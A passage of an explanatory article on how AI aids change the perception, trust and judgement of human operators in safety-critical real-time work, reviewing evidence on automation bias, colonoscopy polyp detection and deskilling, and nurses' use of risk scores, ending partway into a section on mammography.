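# How AI Systems Change Operators' Perception, Judgement and Confidence in Real-Time Safety-Critical Tasks

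## Operators, real-time tasks and the kinds of help AI gives

Many people now do safety-critical tasks with help from an AI system. Nurses monitor patients using software that scores the risk of collapse, endoscopists examine the gut while software draws coloured boxes around suspected growths on the screen, and drivers use lane-keeping systems that help them steer. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) lists assistance to aircrew and air traffic controllers among the uses of AI that the aviation industry is already exploring. In all of these tasks a person has to act while events unfold, and the AI affects the outcome partly by changing what that person looks at, believes and leaves to the machine.

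*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025), a commentary by researchers who test people and AI together, uses three invented scenarios to illustrate how AI help can go wrong. In the first, a passenger jet is on final approach to San Francisco when an AI weather monitor misses a microburst, a short and violent downdraught. Neither the crew nor the autopilot gets a warning that the aircraft no longer has enough lift, and by the time the crew notices, it is losing height fast. They add power, abandon the landing, go round and land safely. In the second, a nurse is working the night shift on an understaffed surgical wing where most alarms mean nothing. A dashboard that rates patients' vital signs second by second tags one chart "low risk", and the nurse moves on. Minutes later the patient's oxygen plunges. The algorithm had missed a slow rise in heart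 rate over several hours. In the third, a nuclear plant has cut its control-room staff because an AI warning system now sorts the alarms. The system labels a gradual drop in coolant pressure benign and filters it out, so the engineer learns of the problem only when other subsystems start to fail. The team prevents a meltdown, but the damage keeps the plant offline for weeks.

These stories are one-sided. The AI is wrong in each, and they leave out the many nights when the same dashboard spares the nurse a string of false alarms. But they accurately show how harm occurs when the AI gives a competent person no particular reason to look. The plant's managers had also cut the staff who might have caught the AI's mistake, in anticipation of its benefits.

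### The operator and the clock

An operator is the person responsible for a process while it runs, such as a pilot, nurse, controller or plant engineer. The term excludes the company that built the AI and the hospital or airline that bought it, though both strongly influence what the operator can do.

A real-time task is one in which the situation keeps changing while the operator decides, so delay can do harm. A radiologist can set a stored scan aside and return to it later, but an endoscopist withdrawing the camera may have a given patch of bowel wall in view for only a few seconds. Checking an AI's output also takes time. This is easier at a desk than on final approach, where the aircraft keeps moving while the pilot checks.

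A task is safety-critical if failure can kill or injure people or do serious physical damage. For aircraft, *Towards Safe Collaboration Between Autonomous Pilots and Human Crews* (Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues) lists loss of control, aircraft damage, loss of life and mission failure as the outcomes that safety mechanisms exist to prevent.

Two measures of performance recur in the research. Unaided performance is how well the operator does the task without the AI, and joint performance is how well the operator and AI do it together. Joint performance may be no better than that of the operator alone or the AI alone.

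### Five kinds of AI behaviour

An AI aid is an AI system that informs, advises or acts alongside an operator. Its help falls roughly into five kinds: highlighting something, scoring or recommending, cueing a movement, handling steps of a procedure, and acting alone while the operator supervises.

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) provides a way to classify these kinds of help. It divides the work that a machine can take over into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. At each stage the machine may do a little or nearly everything. The degree of automation is how much of the work the machine does across all four stages. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens cared about which stages to automate, and how far, because automation changes human activity and does not merely replace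 it.

| AI behaviour | Example | Stage that the machine takes on | What the operator still does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highlighting | A box around a possible growth on live video | Acquiring information, with some analysis | Judges what the thing is and what to do about it |
| Scoring or recommending | A percentage for the risk that a patient will need emergency care | Analysing; also deciding, if the aid proposes an action | Weighs the output against everything else and chooses |
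| Cueing a movement | A vibration that prompts a person to lean or steer back | Deciding, from moment to moment | Makes the movement |
| Handling procedure steps | Software that picks the checklist for a fault and completes some of its items | Deciding and part of acting | Follows the progress and does the remaining steps |
| Acting alone under supervision | An automated pilot that flies around danger | All four | Watches, and takes over when needed |

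The categories overlap. A box on a video image gives the operator a judgement, even though it looks like pure information, because software classified the pixels before the box appeared. A movement cue is also a recommendation, but it has its own row because a person can physically follow it before thinking about it, which is hardly possible with a percentage.

Regulators draw similar lines. In EASA's scheme, Level 0 is background analysis with no direct contact with the user. At Level 1, AI supports a person in acquiring information, analysing it or deciding, which includes highlighting, scoring and most cues. At Level 2, the system makes decisions or takes actions automatically under human oversight, as in the bottom two rows of the table. Level 3 is advanced automation with little or no human intervention in real time. EASA's concept paper, released for comment in June 2026, describes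 Level 3 operations in which the human end user is remote or absent, so there is little operator behaviour to study at that level.

Jamieson and Skraaning, who draw on twenty years of realistic simulator studies in process control, report that human-factors models of this sort have been of little use for predicting how people and automation will perform. This is a serious objection to predicting an aid's effect from its row in the table, but the four stages can still be used to describe where the machine is involved in the work.

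### Situation awareness

Situation awareness means perceiving what is happening, understanding it, and projecting what comes next. The nurse in the invented ward would have had it if she had seen the heart rate, recognised its steady climb over hours as a warning, and expected the collapse. Endsley (1995) set out the standard theory in *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* and named attention and working memory, which are both in short supply in a real-time task, as the critical limits on situation awareness.

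An aid can raise joint performance while the operator understands the situation less well. Agbeyibor and colleagues put 28 people in non-pilot roles in a simulated surveillance aircraft with an automated pilot. The participants had to find and classify ships along a coast. Some were enemy ships, each surrounded by a zone in which the aircraft would take damage. In one version, the automated pilot flew a fixed search pattern, and the participant had to steer it clear of the zones. In the other, the automated pilot avoided the zones by itself.

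The avoidance method uses a control barrier function, a tool from control theory. The designers define a quantity h that is positive when the aircraft is outside a danger zone and zero at its edge. At each moment, the software picks the control input closest to the planned one that still limits how fast h can fall. At the edge, h cannot fall at all. As long as such an input exists, the aircraft never enters the zone.

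With many fast ships, this version reduced damage and made results more consistent across participants, but missions took longer. Only 44.4% of participants then correctly answered a question about the situation, compared with 70.3% with the simpler pilot. With few ships, there was no difference. Part of the gap may come from a harder question, because the questions differed between conditions. One was about how many red targets had appeared, and another was about which quarter of the search area had the fewest ships. Carelessness is a less likely explanation, since eye-tracking showed that participants looked at the display just as much with either pilot.

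Sometimes the danger zones were so close together that no input was safe. The automated pilot then flew into a zone without warning, and participants took damage unless they rerouted it by hand. When a more automated system fails, the operator can be less able to take over.

### Trust and reliance

In their 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, Lee and See distinguish trust from reliance. Trust is an attitude, the operator's expectation that the aid will perform well in the present situation, while reliance is a behaviour, what the operator actually does with the aid. A controller may trust a conflict-detection tool but still ignore it in a busy minute because consulting it takes longer than looking at the radar.

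In their account, beliefs about the aid influence trust, and trust influences the intention to use it. Whether that intention leads to reliance depends on circumstances such as workload, the effort of switching the aid on and the operator's confidence in their own skill. An experimenter therefore cannot infer that people trust an aid just from seeing them follow it.

Operators can rely on automation too much or too little. Lee and See describe the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose automated navigation malfunctioned. The crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. They also describe paper mills where operators rejected automated controllers and lost their benefits. Both cases are failures of calibration, which is the agreement between trust, or confidence, and the actual rate of being right. Making operators more suspicious of automation would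 have helped on the ship but made the problem in the mills worse.

### Automation bias, omission and commission

Automation bias is giving an automated output more weight than the available evidence warrants, as when a driver follows a navigation system into a closed road even though the barrier is in plain view. It leads to two kinds of error. In an omission error, the operator fails to act because the aid gave no alert, like the hypothetical crew who got no microburst warning. In a commission error, the operator follows a wrong output, such as by shutting down a healthy engine that the aid has reported as failing.

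The ward scenario is a borderline case. The nurse did nothing, which looks like omission, but she did nothing because the system gave a wrong output, a tag that read "low risk". Where a score is always on the screen, a low number serves the same function as silence in an alarm system.

The classic measurements come from the 1990s. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 undergraduates flew a simplified simulator. They tracked a target with a joystick, watched four gauges and pressed buttons at points on a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. The aid missed six of 100 events and gave a wrong directive on six more. The students knew that the aid could fail and that their gauges were always right.

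Students with the aid overlooked an average of 2.44 of the six events it missed, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong directives, and nearly a quarter followed all six. Even so, they did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses in 100 against 83.68. Skitka's totals imply, roughly, that the aid added eleven correct responses on the 88 events where it was right and lost six on the twelve where it was silent or wrong. The average loss per event was therefore about four times the average gain. If people had kept treating the aid in the same way as it failed more often, which is far from certain, its overall benefit would have disappeared at a failure rate of about one in five.

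Those participants were students doing a simplified task. But *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of such studies, finds that a related problem, complacency, affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not eliminate it. Complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention, as they do in most real-time work.

The gauges in the experiment were never wrong, so anyone who followed the aid when it contradicted them had clearly given it too much weight. But real instruments do fail, and a pilot who trusts a good aid over a doubtful gauge may be right to do so. A bad outcome does not by itself prove that the pilot was biased.

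EU law has since addressed automation bias. Under the AI Act, according to the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers of high-risk systems must enable the people overseeing them to stay aware that they may rely on the output automatically or too heavily, and to disregard, override or stop the system. Awareness may not be enough to prevent errors. Skitka's students still made errors by following the aid, although they knew it was fallible and, if anything, underestimated it, putting its rate of announcing events at about 81% when it was 94%.

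### Why the same behaviour helps and harms

An AI risk score can improve a nurse's judgement or make it worse. In an experiment on past intensive-care cases, reported in AI Frontiers, nurses' judgement was 53 to 67% better than unaided when the predictions were most correct and 96 to 120% worse when they were most misleading. Why does the same AI behaviour raise joint performance in some cases and lower it in others?

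Part of the answer is that the AI is right in some places and wrong in others, but people also differ in what they do with the same AI. Every student with Skitka's aid received six wrong directives. Many followed all six, and one followed none.

An aid affects what the operator does through perception, trust and control of the procedure. A highlight draws the operator's attention to one part of a scene and, possibly, away from another. Operators' trust in the aid and in themselves determines whether they check an output, follow it or reject it. Control of the procedure concerns who knows which step the work has reached and who can take the next one. An aid can help in one of these ways while doing harm in another. The automated pilot, for example, kept the aircraft safe but left its supervisor less sure of where the ships were.

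## How highlighting on a live image changes what operators see

Much of the evidence on live highlighting comes from colonoscopy. An endoscopist pushes a flexible camera to the far end of the large bowel, then draws it back slowly while inspecting the lining on a monitor. One aim is to find and remove adenomas, benign growths that can turn into cancer. A single colonoscopy misses about 26% of adenomas and 9% of advanced adenomas (the larger or more abnormal ones), according to figures cited in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025). Some of the missed growths are behind a bend, out of the camera's view, while others appear on the screen but the endoscopist does not recognise them.

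An AI aid that draws boxes around polyps, which are growths on the bowel lining, can help only with those that appear on the screen. The camera's processor sends the video to an AI module, where a neural network identifies polyps by their shape and structure. The box then appears on the live video.

When a bright box suddenly appears on a moving image, it draws the endoscopist's eye to a spot they then only have to identify, not find. The box may reveal a polyp they had overlooked, or it may mark a normal fold and waste a moment. Either way, they look at the box while the camera keeps moving, so they give less attention to the lining passing at the edge of the screen. After some hundreds of procedures, an endoscopist may also start to treat an unmarked screen as a clean one and search it less, which makes omission errors more likely.

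### Military experiments on cued targets

Psychologists had measured this trade-off well before AI was used in endoscopy. They called the technique attention cueing: marking a place in a scene so that people look there first. In *Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues*, Yeh, Wickens and Seagull (1998) placed 16 people, half of them military, in a virtual landscape where hills hid tanks, soldiers and land mines. For half of the targets, an arrow showed the direction and became a lock-on frame once the target came into view. Occasionally the landscape also contained a nuclear device. The participants had little reason to expect one, but the experimenters had told them that reporting it took priority over everything else.

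The cues helped people find the targets they expected but made them worse at noticing the nuclear device, an effect researchers call attentional tunnelling. The tunnelling was weaker when the frame lay over the target than when the symbols stayed at a fixed place on the display. Colonoscopy systems draw their boxes over the suspected polyp, the design that produced less tunnelling.

*Display signaling in augmented reality* (Yeh and Wickens, 2001) tested cues that were correct either always or 75% of the time. Sixteen military personnel piloted an unmanned aircraft and searched for camouflaged targets. The less reliable cues helped less but also caused less attentional tunnelling. Yeh's dissertation, *Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality Displays* (2000), likewise reports that people spotted more of the unexpected targets near a cued object when the cues were only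 partly reliable.

A better aid may therefore narrow the search, because operators have good reason to look where it points. This is a problem only when something important falls outside what the designers trained the aid to find. In colonoscopy, inflammatory bowel disease may be an example, since abnormal tissue in these patients can look different from ordinary polyps and may not have been in the training images. The military experiments were small, though, and their unexpected targets, nuclear devices among tanks, were an extreme case.

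### Where endoscopists look

Eye-tracking shows more directly how boxes affect visual search. In *The influence of computer-aided polyp detection systems on reaction time*, Troya, Fitting and colleagues (2022) showed 29 colonoscopy videos to 21 people with varying experience, once with boxes and once without. The software detected polyps faster than the participants, but its boxes did not make the participants faster. With boxes, participants mistook normal lining for polyps more often, and their eyes travelled a shorter distance. Troya and colleagues named longer examinations and deskilling as possible consequences.

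The worry about shorter eye travel is that operators may stop looking at important parts of the image, though it could also mean that they are searching efficiently. The review *Eye tracking technology in endoscopy* describes an experiment in which 18 endoscopists wore eye-tracking glasses for two minutes while withdrawing the camera. Those who looked more at the outer ring of the image tended to have higher polyp detection rates. *Eye movement patterns associated with colorectal adenoma detection* (Ishibashi, Okusa and colleagues, 2025) also starts from the observation that endoscopists who spend more time looking at the screen edges find more adenomas.

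These are correlations, and good endoscopists may differ from weaker ones in many other habits. A randomised trial covered by the American Gastroenterological Association in *Peripheral gaze guidance improves adenoma detection rate* gives stronger evidence of cause. An eye tracker on the monitor followed each endoscopist's gaze, and the system guided it towards the 16 outer cells of a five-by-five grid. Endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 53.3% of patients with guidance and 39.2% without. Observation time was almost the same (8.4 minutes against 8), and detection of advanced adenomas was similar in the two groups. The 18 endoscopists knew when the guidance was on, so extra effort may explain part of the gain.

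These results make it plausible that a box could reduce detection at the edge of the screen, but they do not establish that it does. Troya's participants watched recordings and could not steer the camera, and total eye travel does not separate the edges from the centre. In most trials, any such loss would also have to be smaller than the gain at the marked places, because overall detection increased.

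### Randomised trials of polyp detection

The usual measure is the adenoma detection rate, the percentage of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma. Endoscopists with higher rates prevent more cancers. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, cites a pooled analysis of 44 randomised trials with more than 36,000 patients. The rate was 44.7% with the aid and 36.7% without it. Results vary widely between trials. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes one trial with 685 patients in which the rate rose from 40.4% to 54.8%, and another with 1,058 patients in which it rose from 20.3% to 29.1%.

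In the trial with 685 patients, the gain was mostly in adenomas under 10 mm, which carry little short-term risk. In the pooled analysis, detection of advanced growths rose only from 11.5% to 12.7%. *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy* (Puig and Pellisé, 2026) discusses two trials in people whose stool test had shown blood, a group with more advanced disease. In both trials, endoscopists with the aid found more small growths but no more advanced ones.

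The review *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* found that, alongside the extra detections, withdrawal takes about 9 seconds longer with the aid and endoscopists remove 39% more hyperplastic polyps, which are mostly harmless. The extra time hardly matters, but the needless removals add laboratory costs and worry patients. The aid does not always raise detection in ordinary practice. In a three-month trial at Zhou's hospital, the adenoma detection rate was 40.1% with the aid and 41.8% without it, and the unit stopped using it.

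Some of this variation may come from differences in the endoscopists' experience. Bernhofer, Prosenz and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of artificial intelligence on the adenoma detection rate*, compared Austrian endoscopists who used an AI aid in 2020 with records from 2017 and 2018, before the department had one. Trainees' adenoma detection rate was 42.9% with the aid and 21.5% in the older records, while experts' was 39.8% and 33.3%. The samples were small and the mix of patients differed between groups. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy improves adenoma detection rates in routine colonoscopy practice*, trainees found adenomas in 51.5% of colonoscopies with AI assistance and 27.2% without, but only 33 of their colonoscopies were AI-assisted. Experienced endoscopists showed no significant gain in adenoma detection.

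Other trials have found that experience makes no difference. The disagreement is partly over the definition of "inexperienced", which in one of these trials meant having done fewer than 2,000 colonoscopies. Bernhofer and colleagues set the cutoff for trainees at 500.

### The Norwegian three-phase trial

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists who each aimed to do at least 100 colonoscopies without an AI aid, then 100 with it, then 100 more without it. Seven were inexperienced, with 100 to 1,000 previous colonoscopies, and six had done more than 1,000. They worked at a university hospital, a local hospital and a busy outpatient practice between November 2021 and June 2025. The analysis covered 5,013 procedures.

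The main measure was the percentage of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. Norway's national endoscopy registry uses this measure because it requires no laboratory result. The endoscopist estimates the polyp's size by eye, comparing it with an instrument of known dimensions.

| Endoscopists | Before the aid | With the aid | After its removal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
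| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% (216 of 678) | 39.5% (257 of 651) | 36.3% (173 of 476) |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% (304 of 1,075) | 26.7% (291 of 1,088) | 27.2% (284 of 1,045) |

After adjustment for differences between patients, the inexperienced group's odds of finding a polyp were 1.43 times as high with the aid as without it. The 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 1.11 to 1.84. All seven inexperienced endoscopists had a higher detection rate with the aid, although for one the rise was only from 22.0% to 23.2%.

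Practice probably does not explain the improvement, because skill gained through practice should have lasted into the final phase, and the improvement did not. The inexperienced endoscopists had presumably learned something between the phases, since their procedures with the aid took place on average almost a year after those without it. The group's raw rate after the aid was removed, 36.3%, was still above the original 31.9%, but mostly because the endoscopists' shares of the work had changed. Three endoscopists with fairly low starting rates did only 14 to 25 colonoscopies each in the final phase, so the others counted for more. If every endoscopist had kept their original rate, this change alone would have raised the group's rate to about 35.8%. Pedersen and colleagues used a model that accounts for differences between endoscopists and got an odds ratio of 1.03 for the final phase against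 the first, with an interval from 0.79 to 1.34.

The experienced endoscopists did not improve overall with the aid, as three had higher rates with it and three had lower. Their unaided rates ranged from 11.6% to 37.3%, and someone at 11.6% presumably has room to improve, so the explanation that their skill left little for the aid to add is not wholly convincing. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that experienced endoscopists may have been less willing to use the software well. Some users found its sound signal disturbing, and false boxes could be tiring.

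The Norwegian measure may also have missed a benefit, because it leaves out polyps below 5 mm. In randomised trials, much of the gain is in adenomas of 5 mm or less, so experienced endoscopists could have found many more tiny adenomas with the aid without changing the Norwegian result. Pedersen and colleagues treat this exclusion as partly a strength, because critics often say that these aids add only tiny polyps with little potential for harm. On that view, the inexperienced group's gain is more impressive because it was in larger polyps, although inexperienced endoscopists may overestimate polyp size.

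### What happened in Poland when the aid was off

Deskilling is a fall in unaided performance after a period of working with an aid. The best-known evidence for it in medicine is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). Four Polish centres introduced a box-drawing aid in November and December 2021 as part of a larger trial. From then on, the equipment automatically switched the aid on or off according to the date of the examination. The researchers looked back at colonoscopies done without the aid in about the three months before its introduction and the three months after. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the introduction, to give the endoscopists time to get used to the aid.

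The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of nearly 28 years of experience. Their unaided adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6 percentage points (interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds ratio was 0.69. The number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy did not change (0.062 before and 0.063 after), so the additional adenomas they missed were probably among the less dangerous ones.

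Budzyń and colleagues think people who regularly get help become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it. They cite Troya's finding of shorter eye movements and a mammography experiment in which readers detected less when they expected AI support.

Differences between the patients are another possible cause. On 1 January 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, and the four centres used the free capacity to take more people from their waiting lists. The total number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 before the aid was introduced to 1,382 afterwards, including those done with the aid. Patients in the later period were slightly younger, and age strongly affects the chance of having an adenoma. The researchers adjusted for age, but only by dividing patients into under 60 and 60 or over. Zhou suspects that differences between the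 patient groups remained. She also objects that the study doesn't include withdrawal times. Endoscopists find fewer adenomas when they hurry, and they may have hurried more as the centres got busier.

In the months after the aid arrived, endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3% of 734 colonoscopies with the boxes on and in 22.4% of those without them. Both rates were lower than the 28.4% from before the aid arrived, which makes the decline harder to explain. Detection would fall both with and without the boxes if the later patients had fewer adenomas, or if the endoscopists had begun to search less carefully all the time.

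Budzyń and colleagues argue that randomised trials overstate the aid's benefit if the endoscopists in them also got worse at working without it. In the Polish data, comparing only the later months would suggest that the aid raised detection by about three points, even though aided detection was no higher than unaided detection had been the previous autumn. Zhou replies that nobody can tell whether other trials have this problem without checking, for each one, whether the endoscopists in the comparison group had worked with the aid. The argument also assumes that exposure to the aid caused the Polish decline, which is disputed.

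### Comparing the Polish and Norwegian results

The experienced Norwegian endoscopists are the closest match for the Polish ones. Their unaided rate hardly changed, from 28.3% before the aid to 27.2% after its removal. The studies differ in almost every other respect, so this result may not contradict the Polish one.

| | Budzyń and colleagues, Poland | Pedersen and colleagues, Norway |
| --- | --- | --- |
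| Endoscopists | 19 experienced | 6 experienced, 7 inexperienced |
| Measure | At least one adenoma or cancer | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more |
| Design | Look back at two periods of about three months | Planned trial, with each person passing through three phases |
| Exposure | Aid on for some examinations and off for others | Aid on for one whole phase, then gone |
| Unaided colonoscopies by experienced endoscopists | 795 before, 648 after | 1,075 before, 1,045 after |
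| Odds ratio for those endoscopists, after against before | 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89) | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |

The most important difference is when the researchers measured unaided performance. The Polish endoscopists were still using the aid on other days, while the Norwegians had given it up altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any decline may disappear after the aid is withdrawn. If so, something like "a lapse in vigilance" would describe what happened in Poland better than "deskilling". A temporary lapse can still hurt patients. Many hospitals will have the aid in only some rooms, or lose it for a day when equipment fails, which is closer to the Polish arrangement than the Norwegian one.

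The difference in measures could also explain part of the gap. If endoscopists grew careless only about very small adenomas, the Polish rate would fall but the Norwegian rate would not. The unchanged number of advanced adenomas in Poland fits this explanation but only weakly supports it, because advanced adenomas were so rare that the study could easily have missed a change.

The two studies' headline results differ, but their confidence intervals overlap between 0.76 and 0.89, so both are compatible with a modest loss. For the Norwegian experts, an odds ratio of 0.76 would mean a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. The Norwegian trial therefore makes a loss as large as the Polish estimate unlikely on the measure it used, but it cannot rule out a loss of several percentage points.

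Pedersen and colleagues planned 688 colonoscopies per phase for each experience group, aiming for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 35%. By the usual formula for comparing two percentages, that requires about 1,370 per phase, which the trial reached only with both groups combined. The inexperienced group did just 476 colonoscopies in the last phase, so the chance of a real five-point change in that group being statistically significant was less than half. The trial observed neither deskilling nor lasting learning, but this does not establish that neither occurred.

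The Polish researchers did not calculate a sample size in advance, and their interval includes both trivial and severe losses. Their data can show that unaided detection fell in the months after the aid arrived, but cannot separate the effect of the aid from those of the suspended screening programme, the waiting lists and the season. The Norwegian design handles differences between endoscopists better because each person served as their own comparison. However, it has no group that went without the aid throughout, so a slow loss of skill and a gain from ordinary practice could cancel out.

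A longer Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues suggests that the aid does not cause deskilling. Over three years, endoscopists' unaided detection rates did not decline after the aid was introduced, and those who were already good at finding adenomas learned faster. The commentary *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls this a reassuring signal. Pedersen and colleagues are more cautious because endoscopists may improve over three years for reasons unrelated to the aid.

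### Trainees who learned with the aid

An aid might disturb the habits of an endoscopist with 28 years of practice, while a beginner is still forming habits. Orzeszko's team in Krakow studied six endoscopists, three trained with the highlighting boxes on and three without. Each did at least 500 supervised procedures during training. The team then analysed the first 1,000 unaided colonoscopies each performed afterwards, 6,000 in all.

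Operators who had learned with the aid found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, compared with 30.3% for those who had learned without it. They also found more sessile lesions, flat growths that are easy to overlook (12.5% against 7.1%). The difference for advanced adenomas was small and not significant, but the study had little chance of detecting one. Patients in the two groups were similar in age, sex and reason for the examination. The higher detection rates are the opposite of what deskilling would produce.

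The comparison is weak because it involves only two groups of three endoscopists. The confidence interval is narrow, from 2.9 to 7.6 points, because there were six thousand patients, but individual endoscopists differ a great deal. In the Norwegian trial, the seven inexperienced endoscopists had rates ranging from 22.0% to 46.2% before any of them had used the aid. With that much variation, two groups of three could easily differ by five points by chance, or because one group had a better teacher.

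If the effect is real, the amount and timing of exposure may explain why it did not appear among the Norwegians. The Krakow trainees learned the procedure with the boxes in view, for 500 examinations or more. The Norwegian endoscopists had all done at least 100 colonoscopies before the study and then used the aid for about 100 more.

Orzeszko and colleagues suggest that frequent alerts during training taught their endoscopists to inspect the bowel more thoroughly. The group trained with the aid did take longer to withdraw the scope, 9 minutes versus 8, although times were missing for 38% of procedures. If the habit they kept from training was slower inspection, a training programme might get much of the same benefit by requiring a longer withdrawal, without boxes on the screen.

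## How risk scores and recommendations change judgement

A risk score is harder to check than a box on an endoscopist's screen. The endoscopist can look inside the box, but a risk score combines many measurements, often taken over several hours, and the operator sees only the resulting number. To judge whether a score of 15% is reasonable, a nurse has to go through the patient's chart herself, which is the work she hoped the score would save her.

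### The Ohio State patient-monitoring experiment

Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods, engineers at Ohio State University, tested how such a score affects nurses' judgement. They recruited 450 nursing students, mostly undergraduates with varying amounts of clinical training, and 12 licensed nurses. Each participant reviewed ten past intensive-care cases as though monitoring the patients remotely, and rated how concerned they were about each patient. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) gives the rating scale as 0 to 10, while the researchers' article in AI Frontiers gives it as 1 to 10. Good performance meant high concern for the emergency patients and low concern for the others.

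Participants always saw the patient's demographics, vital signs and laboratory results. In one condition, the AI added nothing. In another, it showed the percentage likelihood that the patient needed emergency attention as a solid red bar. In a third, it annotated the vital signs to highlight data relevant to the patient's condition, and in a fourth, it did both.

In this experiment, mentioned earlier, judgement was 53 to 67% better with the most correct predictions and 96 to 120% worse with the most misleading ones. In the AI Frontiers chart, these percentages show the change in concern relative to how well participants distinguished emergencies from non-emergencies without AI, not error rates. For example, if participants without AI rated their concern 3 points higher on average for emergency patients than for the others, a 60% improvement would widen that gap to 4.8 points. A 100% loss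 would eliminate the gap, and a 120% loss would reverse it, so participants would be slightly more concerned about the patients who did not need emergency care.

The figures cover only the two ends of a range, so they do not measure the effect of a typical prediction. They also cannot be converted directly into numbers of patients harmed, because two nurses who rate their concern about a patient at 5 and 7 might still make the same decision about whether to call a doctor.

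The losses may have been larger than the gains because the algorithm struggled with some cases that nurses without AI handled easily. Its misleading predictions led participants to misclassify these cases, where their judgement had the most room to worsen because it was good without AI. This happened even though nurses and the algorithm had different strengths and could have compensated for each other's errors.

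Annotations did not prevent this. Annotations alone had effects similar to those of predictions but weaker, and adding them to a prediction made no significant difference. Performance fell sharply even when the annotated data did not support the prediction. Rayo said that the red bar "roundly overwhelmed" whatever effect the annotations had.

The most likely reason is that participants had to judge how worried to be, and they could read that directly from the percentage. With an annotation, they still had to decide what a highlighted heart rate meant and whether it outweighed a reassuring number, and a student may not know. The colour and size of the bar may also have mattered, but the experiment did not vary them.

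The experiment included only 12 licensed nurses, so it provides little evidence about whether experienced nurses are better at resisting bad predictions, although the analysis did account for differences in clinical experience. The cases were historical, so no patient got worse while a participant was deciding, and participants could not examine patients in person. The sample is still much larger than usual for this team, whose earlier projects mostly had 20 to 30 participants.

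### How much weight a score should get

Operators should let an AI output change their minds, but only as far as the output is informative. Odds are a convenient way to calculate how far.

Suppose one patient in ten on a ward will need emergency care tonight, so the odds for each patient are 1 to 9. The nurse notices that one patient's heart rate has climbed for hours and that he seems confused. The strength of this evidence is its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often such signs appear in patients who will need emergency care than in patients who will not. Multiplying the odds by this ratio gives the new odds. If the ratio is 18, the new odds are 18 to 9, or 2 to 1, which is a risk of 67%.

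Then the AI tags the patient "low risk". If 40% of patients who deteriorate get this tag, compared with 80% of those who stay stable, its likelihood ratio is 0.5. The tag therefore halves the odds of deterioration to 1 to 1, a risk of 50%. The nurse should be less worried than before, but she should certainly still go to the bedside.

If she instead gives the tag a ratio of 0.05, the odds fall to 1 to 10 and the risk to 9%. This is just under the 10% she began with, so the tag has cancelled the strong warning she saw herself. That ratio would be right only for a much better AI that gave the tag to just 4% of the patients who deteriorate.

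| Likelihood ratio the nurse gives the tag | Odds of an emergency | Risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (the tag adds nothing) | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 0.8 | 1.6 to 1 | 62% |
| 0.5 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 0.05 | 1 to 10 | 9% |

A real score can be less informative than the one in this example. Sánchez describes an independent evaluation, covering 38,455 hospital stays, of the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals had adopted. The model detected 33% of sepsis cases and gave no alert for 83% of the patients without sepsis. The absence of an alert therefore had a likelihood ratio of 0.67 divided by 0.83, or about 0.8. A nurse with good reason to suspect sepsis should have remained almost as suspicious when no alert came.

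So far, the calculation has assumed that the tag is independent evidence. But the AI probably computed it from the same vital signs that the nurse has just read, and in that case multiplying the two ratios counts those readings twice. The correct ratio for the tag is the one that applies among patients who show the signs she has already seen:

odds after = odds before × ratio for her evidence × ratio for the tag, given her evidence

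Suppose the algorithm tends to miss slow rises in heart rate. It will then tag most patients with a slow rise as low risk, whether or not they are about to deteriorate. If it tags 72% of those who deteriorate and 80% of those who do not, the ratio is 0.9 and the risk falls only from 67% to 64%. If the tag depends only on readings the nurse has already fully accounted for, the ratio is 1 and the risk stays at 67%. In practice nobody uses all the information in a chart, so the nurse should still give some weight to an algorithm that uses the same numbers better than she does.

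A percentage is easier to misuse than a tag because it looks like a final answer. Suppose a well-calibrated AI displays a 5% risk for a patient on this ward. That is odds of 1 to 19, compared with the ward's usual 1 to 9, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 0.47. If the nurse's own evidence is independent of the AI's, the combined risk is 49%. If she adopts the displayed 5% instead, she underestimates the risk by a factor of almost ten.

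Ignoring the AI can be just as serious a mistake. If the nurse has noticed nothing unusual and a "high risk" output has a likelihood ratio of 9, her estimate should rise from 10% to 50%.

### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known medical experiment on wrong recommendations, though its task was not real-time. Twenty-seven radiologists assigned 50 stored mammograms to categories on BI-RADS, the standard scale for describing breast images. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each mammogram. Its suggestions were right for the first ten and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40.

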